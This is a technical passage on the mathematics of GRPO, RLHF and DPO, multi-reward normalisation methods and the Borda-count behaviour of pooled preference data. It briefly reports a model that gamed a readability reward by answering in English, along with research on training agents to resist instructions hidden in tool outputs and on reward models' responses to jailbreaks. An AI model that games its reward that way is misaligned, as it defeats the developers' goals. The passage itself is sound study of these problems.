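In a very large sampled group, the mean and standard deviation are close to those of the old policy as a whole. Leaving out the penalty, the objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r(x,y)]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the old policy. Dividing the reward by $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ has the same effect on the solution as multiplying $\beta$ by it. When the policy concentrates on one response, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty counts for less.

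### The direction of the penalty

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. RLHF uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over responses from the policy, while $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ averages over responses from the reference policy. Vojnovic and Yun call the second the reverse KL divergence, but many other authors use that name for the first.

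GRPO's penalty, $u-\log u-1$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, has the same average as RLHF's for responses from the current policy but a different gradient, because training holds the sampled responses fixed. The derivatives with respect to the probability of a response are

| Penalty | Derivative |
|---|---|
| GRPO's penalty | $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ |
| $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ | $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ |
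| $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $1+\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |

The first two differ only by a constant, which has no effect because the probabilities must sum to one. GRPO therefore trains as if its penalty were the divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

If a response is 1,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, GRPO's penalty pushes its log-probability down with a strength of just under $\beta$, compared with 6.9$\beta$ for RLHF's penalty. If the response is 1,000 times less probable, GRPO's penalty pushes its log-probability up with a strength of 999$\beta$, while the strength of RLHF's is still 6.9$\beta$. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop a response from becoming common, but strongly resists its disappearance.

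The penalty is much milder when applied per token. If the probability of a 40-token response falls by the same factor of 1,000, spread evenly across its tokens, each token is only 16 percent less probable, and the penalty pushes each token's probability up with a strength of about 0.19$\beta$.

### The fixed point

At a stationary policy, the push from the advantage and the push from the penalty cancel for every response. Let $a(y)$ be the expected advantage of response $y$ when the rest of its sampled group comes from the stationary policy $\pi^*$ itself. The condition is $a(y)+\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*-1)=0$, which gives

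$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-a(y)/\beta}.$$

Vojnovic and Yun's equation also subtracts the policy's average advantage from $a(y)$, but this average is zero because the advantages in every sampled group sum to zero.

RLHF instead multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalises, which is logarithmic pooling. GRPO's factor is close to the exponential $e^{a/\beta}$ when $a/\beta$ is near zero. Both are about 1.11 when $a/\beta$ is 0.1, but at 0.9 GRPO's factor is 10 and the exponential is 2.5. At −9, GRPO's factor is 0.1 and the exponential is about 0.0001, so GRPO leaves bad responses more probable than RLHF does.

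The factor becomes infinite at $a(y)=\beta$, so the expected advantage of every response the policy produces must stay below $\beta$. This is possible because a good response's advantage shrinks as the response becomes common and is compared mostly with copies of itself.

The equation also has $\pi^*$ on both sides, because $a(y)$ depends on what else the policy produces. The ratio of two responses' probabilities can therefore depend on other responses, unlike in the logarithmic pool behind DPO.

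### A question with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.2, and $\beta=0.5$. With sampled groups of two, the better answer has an advantage of 1 against the worse answer and 0 against itself. If its final probability is $p$, its expected advantage is $1-p$, and the equation becomes

$$p=\frac{0.2}{1-(1-p)/0.5},$$

which has the solution $p=0.653$. In large sampled groups, the expected advantage of the better answer is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and $p=0.871$. Neither calculation uses the size of the difference in reward. RLHF multiplies the better answer's odds by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward gap.

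| Method | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sampled groups of two | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| GRPO, large sampled groups | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| RLHF | 0.649 | 0.234 |

GRPO discards how strongly the judge prefers an answer. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, this loses information, because judges choose the better answer 73 percent of the time when the reward gap is 1 but only 52 percent when it is 0.1. RLHF hardly changes the policy at a gap of 0.1, while GRPO more than triples the better answer's probability at either gap.

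If rewards are random, the result can still depend on how strong a preference is. Suppose that a judge compares each sampled pair afresh, instead of a reward model giving each answer a fixed score. In groups of two, the better answer ends at 0.426 if it wins 73 percent of comparisons and at 0.217 if it wins 52 percent. Vojnovic and Yun state their result for large groups in terms of expected rewards, but their standard deviation leaves out any randomness in an answer's own reward, so the value of 0.871 applies only to fixed rewards.

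At the values of $\beta$ that developers use, the reference policy may matter very little. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun also give as the default in Hugging Face's training library. With this value and fixed rewards, GRPO's stationary policy gives the better answer a probability of at least 0.96 when answers are sampled in groups of two, and above 0.998 when the groups are large, however rare the answer was under the reference policy. If the answer's reference probability were one in a million and the reward gap were 0.1, RLHF with the same $\beta$ would raise that probability only to about one in 80,000. In practice, GRPO would almost never sample such a rare answer, so it could not learn to prefer it. Training would settle at the stationary policy, but a real run may stop long before reaching it.

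With more than two answers, large sampled groups retain some information about the size of the reward differences. The table shows the solutions for the four drain responses, with helpfulness as the reward, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.5$.

| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sampled groups of two | 0.683 | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
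| GRPO, large sampled groups | 0.869 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| RLHF | 0.512 | 0.230 | 0.188 | 0.069 |

Both versions of GRPO give more probability to the best response than RLHF does. Raising response 2's score from 0.6 to 0.99 would change the solution for large sampled groups but not the one for sampled groups of two, which depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by ten would change neither solution, but RLHF's probabilities would all move to between 0.22 and 0.27.

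### Changes that restore the RLHF solution

Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO recovers the RLHF solution if it multiplies each penalty term by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ and stops dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying by this ratio makes the gradient account for how often the new policy would produce each response.

Correcting only the penalty restores logarithmic pooling, but the pooling combines the reference policy with the expected advantage instead of the reward. In the two-answer example, the better answer then has probability 0.649 at either gap when sampled groups have two answers. With large sampled groups, its probability rises to 1 because the standard deviation shrinks faster than the corrected penalty grows. There can be more than one stationary policy when $\beta$ is large.

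Removing only the division gives 0.653 at a gap of 1 and 0.236 at a gap of 0.1, again in large sampled groups. These values are close to RLHF's, so the division causes nearly all of the difference from RLHF in this example. The direction of the penalty matters more when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.04$ and a gap of 1, the worse answer still has a probability of about 3 percent, while RLHF practically eliminates it.

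With both changes, GRPO has the same solution as RLHF with every reward multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, because the mean that GRPO subtracts from each response's reward includes that reward. The factor has little effect with sixteen responses, but with two it is equivalent to doubling $\beta$. Dr. GRPO makes the second change but has no penalty, so it does not reach this solution.

### A common form for the gradient

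Another way to compare alignment methods is to look at their updates instead of their solutions. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of several methods in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}C(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The methods differ in where the responses come from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns the reward into the coefficient $C$. Training raises a token's probability when $C$ is positive and lowers it when $C$ is negative.

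| Method | Source of responses | Coefficient $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | example responses | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | fine-tuned model | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| DPO | pairs from fine-tuned model | $\pm\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ |
| PPO | current policy | advantage from value model |
| GRPO | current policy | $A_i+\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ |

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. Unlike the original DPO, DeepSeek's version divides the log-probabilities by response length and leaves a factor of $\beta$ out of the gradient. The GRPO row assumes one update per round of sampling and shows the penalty's contribution separately from the advantage.

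DeepSeek tested two of these differences on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. Rejection sampling from the current policy did about as well as sampling from the initial model early in training, but clearly better later, when the two models differed more. GRPO did better still. Its coefficient can be negative and varies with the reward, whereas rejection sampling discards wrong answers and weights all correct ones equally. The experiment supports using fresh data and graded coefficients, but it does not compare GRPO with DPO.

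### The same pairs with different weights

With rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, GRPO's update is proportional to the difference between the average gradients of the two sets. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) point out that this difference is an average over all pairs of a correct and a wrong response. The same rearrangement works for any rewards. Leaving out clipping, length and the penalty, it gives

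$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{1}{K^2s}\sum_{r_i>r_j}(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. DPO's gradient contains the same differences between a better and a worse response, also with positive weights. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* therefore calls the methods "pairwise equivalent" up to these weights.

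But the weights can be very different. The table shows each pair's share of the total weight in the drain example, with helpfulness as the reward.

| Pair | DPO on all pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 21% | 13% |
| 1–3 | 19% | 16% |
| 1–4 | 15% | 32% |
| 2–3 | 17% | 3% |
| 2–4 | 13% | 19% |
| 3–4 | 16% | 16% |

DPO gives the most weight to pair 1–2, the only pair that the policy orders wrongly. GRPO weights each pair by its difference in reward, regardless of the policy's current order, so pair 1–4 counts ten times as much as pair 2–3.

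DPO's weight for a pair falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses. GRPO's weight does not, but its training still slows because fewer sampled groups contain the worse response as it becomes rare.

### Two responses instead of sixteen

GRPO comes closest to DPO at DPO's first update on a pair of responses with a clear winner. For such a pair, GRPO's update is half the difference between the winner's gradient and the loser's. DPO's first update is $\beta$ times that, because all its sigmoid weights are 1/2 while the policy and the reference policy are identical.

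Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) build on this case in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. They argue that GRPO's success comes from the contrast between good and bad responses, whereas researchers usually attribute it to large sampled groups, which give an accurate estimate of the expected reward. The contrast works as a control variate, a term that reduces the noise in an estimate without changing its average. On this view, a larger group only makes the estimate of the contrast more precise, so two responses should be enough.

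Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing GRPO with two responses per prompt (2-GRPO) and with sixteen (16-GRPO). 2-GRPO retained 98.1 percent of 16-GRPO's performance with 12.5 percent of the sampled responses and 21 percent of the training time. In the first version of the paper, they described the performance as "on par" and the time saved as over 70 percent.

This is a large saving for a small loss in final score, but the share of the improvement that 2-GRPO keeps depends on the model's score before training. If a model scored 40 before training and 50 after 16-GRPO, 2-GRPO would reach about 49, which is 98.1 percent of the final score but roughly 90 percent of the gain. If the model had started at 47, the same result would mean keeping less than 70 percent of the gain.

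*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, attributes the faster training to the time saved on generating text, which it puts at 60 percent of training time. Cutting generation time eightfold would only reduce total training time to 47.5 percent of the original. The update step must therefore have become much faster too, presumably because it also processes fewer responses.

According to the tutorial, two responses are often too few for hard prompts. At a success rate of 10 percent, a group of two contains both a correct and a wrong answer 18 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a group of sixteen. Much of this gap comes from drawing fewer responses in total, since eight separate groups of two for the same prompt would include at least one mixed pair 80 percent of the time.

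Group size affects the weight each prompt gets as well as the precision of the estimate. At a success rate of $p$, the average update is the difference between the average gradients for correct and wrong answers, multiplied by $p(1-p)$ in 2-GRPO and by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. A prompt with a success rate of 50 percent therefore has 2.8 times the weight of one at 10 percent in 2-GRPO, but only 1.7 times in a large group. Group size can also change the final policy, as Vojnovic and Yun's two solutions, 0.653 and 0.871, show. Wu and colleagues' claim that group size affects only the estimate is therefore too strong for GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation.

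### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu and colleagues show that GRPO, like DPO, learns by contrasting better and worse responses, and that it can do so with groups of only two responses. Many other methods also learn from such contrasts. Any policy gradient that subtracts the sampled group's mean reward, including Dr. GRPO's, can be written as a sum over pairs of responses with positive weights. The policy each method learns depends on these weights and on the data.

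DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, while GRPO trains on responses from a recent version of the policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimal policy for any given way of sampling pairs, but that this policy, unlike IPO's, generally has no closed formula when preferences do not follow a model like Bradley–Terry. The optimal policy can then depend on which pairs the dataset contains. GRPO can also train on older data if developers limit the policy updates and choose the data carefully, according to a derivation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*.

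GRPO also needs something to score every new response, while DPO needs only the recorded choices. When a preference model does the scoring, developers first turn comparisons into numerical rewards. If GRPO then samples only two responses per group, it reduces those rewards to a comparison again, so a preference that was uncertain in the original data becomes a clear win.

In DPO, the reference policy is part of the implicit reward inside the sigmoid, which reproduces RLHF's penalty. GRPO puts the reference policy in a separate penalty with a different gradient. Suppose judges prefer the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, the reference policy gives that answer a probability of 0.2, and $\beta=0.5$, as before. DPO, trained on enough of their labels, raises the better answer's probability to 0.576, and so does RLHF. GRPO with two responses per group raises it to 0.390 if a judge decides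 each comparison afresh. If GRPO uses a reward model fitted to the same labels, the probability reaches 0.653 with two responses per group and 0.871 with large groups.

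## Several rewards in one sampled group

GRPO needs one reward for each response, but developers often train for several criteria at once. The usual practice, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GDPO*, is to add the rewards up and normalise the total. If response $i$ has the reward $r_i^{(k)}$ on criterion $k$, its total is

$$R_i=\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k\,r_i^{(k)},$$

and GRPO's usual formula turns the totals into advantages. The weights $w_k$ are positive, and in the examples below they are 1 unless stated otherwise. This normalised sum has two faults. A reward with a large spread can drown out the others, and very different outcomes can receive the same advantage.

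### Rewards with different spreads

Suppose a safety model scores the four drain responses out of 10, while the helpfulness scores still run from 0 to 1. The totals are (1.0, 6.6, 5.5, 10.0) and the advantages are (−1.48, 0.26, −0.09, 1.31). Safety alone would give (−1.47, 0.21, −0.07, 1.33), so helpfulness has almost no effect.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analyse this fault in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the sampled group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Their method, multi-objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), normalises each reward within the sampled group before adding:

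$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\text{mean}(r_1^{(k)},\dots,r_K^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r_1^{(k)},\dots,r_K^{(k)})}.$$

Both correlations are then 0.71, and the scale of the safety scores no longer matters.

The first experiment used an artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. For each action, the rewards had nearly the same average but very different amounts of noise. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward and learned the other two slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

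They also trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one automatic metric for accuracy and another for readability. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The win rate is against the model before training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
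| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability partly by answering in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. In a similar test with Chinese, 69 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6 percent for MO-GRPO. But when Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, both figures fell to about 1 percent and the win rates were close (71.5 percent for GRPO and 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO). Scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training, also prevented the problem in Japanese. Putting rewards on a reasonable scale therefore seems to matter more than normalising them separately for each prompt.

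MO-GRPO achieved less when the rewards conflicted. With a preference model that favours long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length, it barely changed either score. The MO-GRPO paper presents this as the right outcome, although training brought almost no benefit.

### Different outcomes with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues show the second fault with groups of two sampled responses and two yes-or-no criteria. The normalised sum gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the winner meets one more criterion than the loser or two more. Normalising each reward before summing gives the winner +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. The paper reports these as 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is noticeably larger than the population standard deviation in small groups.

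In the drain example, with both criteria scored from 0 to 1 again, the totals are (1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0).

| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Sum of normalised rewards | −0.14 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Both methods favour the compromise, as MODPO does and λ-DPO's linear pool does not, but the normalised sum pushes it up four times as hard. The reason is in the variance of the total. With $s_k$ for the standard deviation of criterion $k$ and $\rho_{kl}$ for the correlation between two criteria, it is

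$$\text{std}(R)^2=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}w_kw_l\,s_ks_l\,\rho_{kl}.$$

Helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.97 here, so their differences nearly cancel in the total. Each criterion has a standard deviation of 0.356, but the total's is only 0.087. Dividing by such a small number gives a response with a lead of 0.2 an advantage of 1.73, the largest possible in a sampled group of four. If response 2 scored 0.501 on both criteria and response 3 still scored 0.5, response 2's advantage would again be 1.73, whereas summing the normalised rewards would give it 0.004.

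Liu and colleagues describe the fault more broadly as a loss of information, and count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the normalised sum gives two responses the same advantage whenever their totals are equal. But if the weights correctly reflect the value of each criterion, responses with equal totals should get the same advantage.

Normalising each reward before adding them does not always separate the responses. Liu and colleagues claim that their method produces non-zero advantages for three responses where the first two meet only one criterion and the third meets only the other. But the normalised rewards are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which add up to zero for every response.

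### NVIDIA's method

Liu and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA, call their remedy Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward within the sampled group, as in MO-GRPO.
2. Multiply the normalised rewards by their weights and add them up for each response.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

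With equal weights, the method is MO-GRPO plus the third step, which keeps the advantages on the same scale however many rewards there are. If the drain prompt were alone in its batch, this step would give the same advantages as the normalised sum. The method therefore changes how much influence the prompt has relative to others. Suppose the batch also contains a prompt whose four responses score (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.0) on both criteria. The best of these gets an advantage of 1.87, and the compromise on the drain prompt gets 0.30. Under the normalised sum they would get 1.33 and 1.73, so the narrow compromise would be reinforced more strongly.

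On tool calling, where a model must choose software functions and fill in their arguments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with NVIDIA's method, compared with 30.2 percent with the normalised sum. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7 percent with NVIDIA's method and 76.3 percent with the normalised sum. When the standard deviation was removed from GRPO, as in Dr. GRPO, no answers were correctly formatted. This may be because the correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, outweighed the format reward, which was 0 or 1.

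The researchers also trained reasoning models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME in percent, with the percentage of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Normalised sum | NVIDIA's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
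| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

NVIDIA's method produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen comparisons across five benchmarks and three models. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling with much smaller batches. With two rewards, accuracy on new prompts was 0.474 for NVIDIA's method and 0.479 for the normalised sum; with three, it was 0.446 and 0.397; and with four, 0.516 and 0.519. NVIDIA's method scored higher only with three rewards, where the normalised sum's results varied widely between runs.

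Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result for NVIDIA's method in *DVAO*. They trained Qwen3 4B Base on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. With NVIDIA's method, the model's average accuracy fell from 25.8 percent before training to 13.4 percent, while 97.8 percent of its answers stayed within the length limit. Without the batch step, the method reached 38.8 percent accuracy, about the same as the normalised sum.

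A derivation in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) suggests one possible cause. With a single reward, if only $M$ of the $B$ prompts in a batch have responses with different rewards, the batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. When one prompt in sixteen is informative, its updates become four times as large. NVIDIA's mathematics runs used dynamic sampling, which discards uninformative sampled groups and so probably limited this effect, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that runs without the batch step sometimes failed to converge, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to optimise molecules, also found the step important for stability.

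### Keeping the total but changing the divisor

Two other 2026 methods also subtract the mean from the total reward but change the divisor. Jiang and colleagues' dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization (DVAO) divides by the sum of the weighted standard deviations, $\sum_k w_ks_k$. This divisor doesn't shrink when criteria conflict, so DVAO's advantages are never larger than those of the normalised sum. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations, $\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}$, so that a reward with a large spread cannot dominate the divisor.

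The table compares them on the drain example. The first column of numbers gives response 2's advantage with its original scores, and the second gives its advantage with 0.501 on both criteria. The last column gives the refusal's advantage when safety is scored out of 10.

| Method | Compromise | Barely better compromise | Refusal, safety out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.31 |
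| MO-GRPO | 0.42 | 0.004 | −0.14 |
| DVAO | 0.21 | 0.002 | 1.08 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.62 | 0.61 | 17.4 |

DVAO corrects the push on a barely better compromise, but the reward with the largest spread still dominates. Jiang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a large spread indicates a strong learning signal. That assumption can fail, as in Ichihara and colleagues' artificial problem, where the largest spread was mostly noise. CorrGRPO corrects neither fault. Hu and colleagues consider larger updates for conflicting rewards useful, and their divisor ignores the scale of the rewards, so the advantages grow with that scale.

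Both methods still did well in their own tests. DVAO reached 42.2 percent accuracy on the 4B model, compared with 39.0 percent for the normalised sum, and kept 99.9 percent of answers within the limit. Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards. Their 7B model solved an average of 51.5 percent of problems on four benchmarks, compared with 48.9 percent for NVIDIA's method and 47.3 percent for GRPO.

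They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.9 percent on a joint measure of usefulness and security when trained with CorrGRPO, and 31.4 percent when trained with GRPO. The model scored 42.0 percent before either training, so part of CorrGRPO's lead is due to GRPO making the model worse. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 1.3 points.

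### What happens to the designer's weights

Normalising each reward also changes the effective weights. Olaleye and colleagues show that a weight of $w_k$ on a normalised reward acts like $w_k/s_k$ on the raw reward, where $s_k$ varies by prompt. Suppose a designer gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5. On a harmless prompt, the safety scores might be (0.98, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99), while helpfulness varies as in the drain example. One point of safety then counts about 25 times as much as one point of helpfulness, although the designer wanted it to count half as much.

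Adding the raw rewards first is therefore correct if the weights represent the value of a point on each criterion. Normalising first makes more sense if the scales are arbitrary and the weights represent how much influence each criterion should have. Fixed scaling factors, like those in the translation test, would remove arbitrary scales and keep the weights the same for every prompt. None of these choices resolves a real conflict between criteria. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that NVIDIA's method still weights the rewards implicitly, so updates for conflicting preferences can interfere with each other.

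Even explicit weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, and only 0.25 clearly increased the number on AIME. They attribute the weak effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

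Normalisation may add to the problem. If one of sixteen responses is too long, its normalised length reward is −3.87, or −1.94 after a weight of 0.5. When half the answers are correct, the normalised correctness rewards are only +1 and −1. But the weights had similarly little effect under the normalised sum, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Gated rewards

A gated reward, which Liu and colleagues call a conditioned reward, counts only if another reward reaches a threshold $t$:

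$$\tilde r_i^{(k)}=\begin{cases}r_i^{(k)} & \text{if } r_i^{(l)}\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the correctness and length rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. If every sampled answer to a hard question is wrong, training can then only make the answers shorter. Giving the length reward only to correct answers gives all wrong answers the same score and still favours the shorter of two correct ones, which a simple sum can't do with any positive weight on length.

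In the drain example, a designer might count helpfulness only if the safety score is at least 0.5. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the totals are (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4). Both careful answers now rank above the refusal, and the instructions without warnings come last. A weighted sum of the original scores cannot produce this order, because either response 1 or response 4 always scores at least as high as response 3. But the threshold creates a sharp jump, because an answer with a safety score of 0.49 gets no credit for helpfulness.

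Gating the length reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with NVIDIA's method and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with the normalised sum. The share of overlong answers also rose, to 12.3 and 29.2 percent respectively. Lowering the weight on the length reward then steadily relaxed the length limit, as expected.

Gates also make rewards overlap. In the tool-calling tests by Olaleye and colleagues, every secondary reward was zero unless the accuracy reward was positive, so adding the rewards counted the same success several times. Their method, WAS-PO, first whitens the rewards, transforming them so they are uncorrelated. With three or four rewards, it reached a training reward almost 4 percent higher than NVIDIA's method did, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better.

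Whitening can even train the policy to lower a reward. For two rewards with weights $a>b$, this happens to the second one if their correlation is above $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. On grade-school mathematics problems, a correctness reward and a gated format reward had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13, because correct answers in the wrong format received the largest advantages. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or to leave them unwhitened.

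## What one policy learns from people who disagree

Developers who train on several criteria know which criterion each score measures, but comparisons from different people usually aren't labeled with who made them. DPO or a reward model then fits a single reward to all the comparisons. With enough data, that reward ranks the responses in a predictable order, but the order may not match what people value on average.

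### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B by 3 units of utility, and the other 30 percent prefer B by 10. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, so someone in the majority picks A with probability $\sigma(3)=0.953$ and someone in the minority almost never does. In the pooled data, A wins with probability

$$0.7\,\sigma(3)+0.3\,\sigma(-10)=0.667.$$

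DPO's best fit is therefore a gap of $\log(0.667/0.333)=0.69$ in favour of A. But the average difference in utility is $0.7\cdot3-0.3\cdot10=-0.9$, so B is better on average. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1,000, whereas the policy that maximises average utility under the same KL penalty would divide them by about 8,000.

The comparisons barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at −10. If these people preferred B by 100 units, they would make almost the same choices. More data would not help, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.69 produces the same anonymous comparisons, and in that population A really is better on average.

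### Why the fitted reward follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward learns from such data. They call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is one example. They prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses:

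$$\text{BC}(y)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(y\succ y_j).$$

Here a response has a probability of 1/2 of being preferred to itself. The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

The theorem has three conditions. The data must be unlimited, every pair must appear equally often, and the model must be free to give each response any score. A short argument then explains the result. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score $\hat r(y)$ is zero, which means that the predicted wins of each response add up to its actual wins:

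$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y_j)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(y\succ y_j).$$

The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, and the right side is $K$ times the Borda count, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The same holds for DPO's implicit rewards, although the trained policy's probabilities also depend on the reference policy. IPO maximises a Borda count directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites Borda count as the most notable rule that preference training applies without its designers choosing a voting rule.

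If people always pick the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings, so each person contributes a rank rather than an amount of utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordering responses by Borda count matches ordering them by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some people care far more about one particular response.

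Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which harms the poorer students much more than it benefits the others. However, the researchers don't conclude that stronger preferences should always count for more, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

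Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. In the drain example, an annotator who wants response 1 to win and thinks the refusal is the worst answer could claim to prefer the refusal to response 2, the main rival. This would lower response 2's Borda count.

The theorem also applies when labels based on different criteria are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues, in which some labels record helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

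| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score from a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

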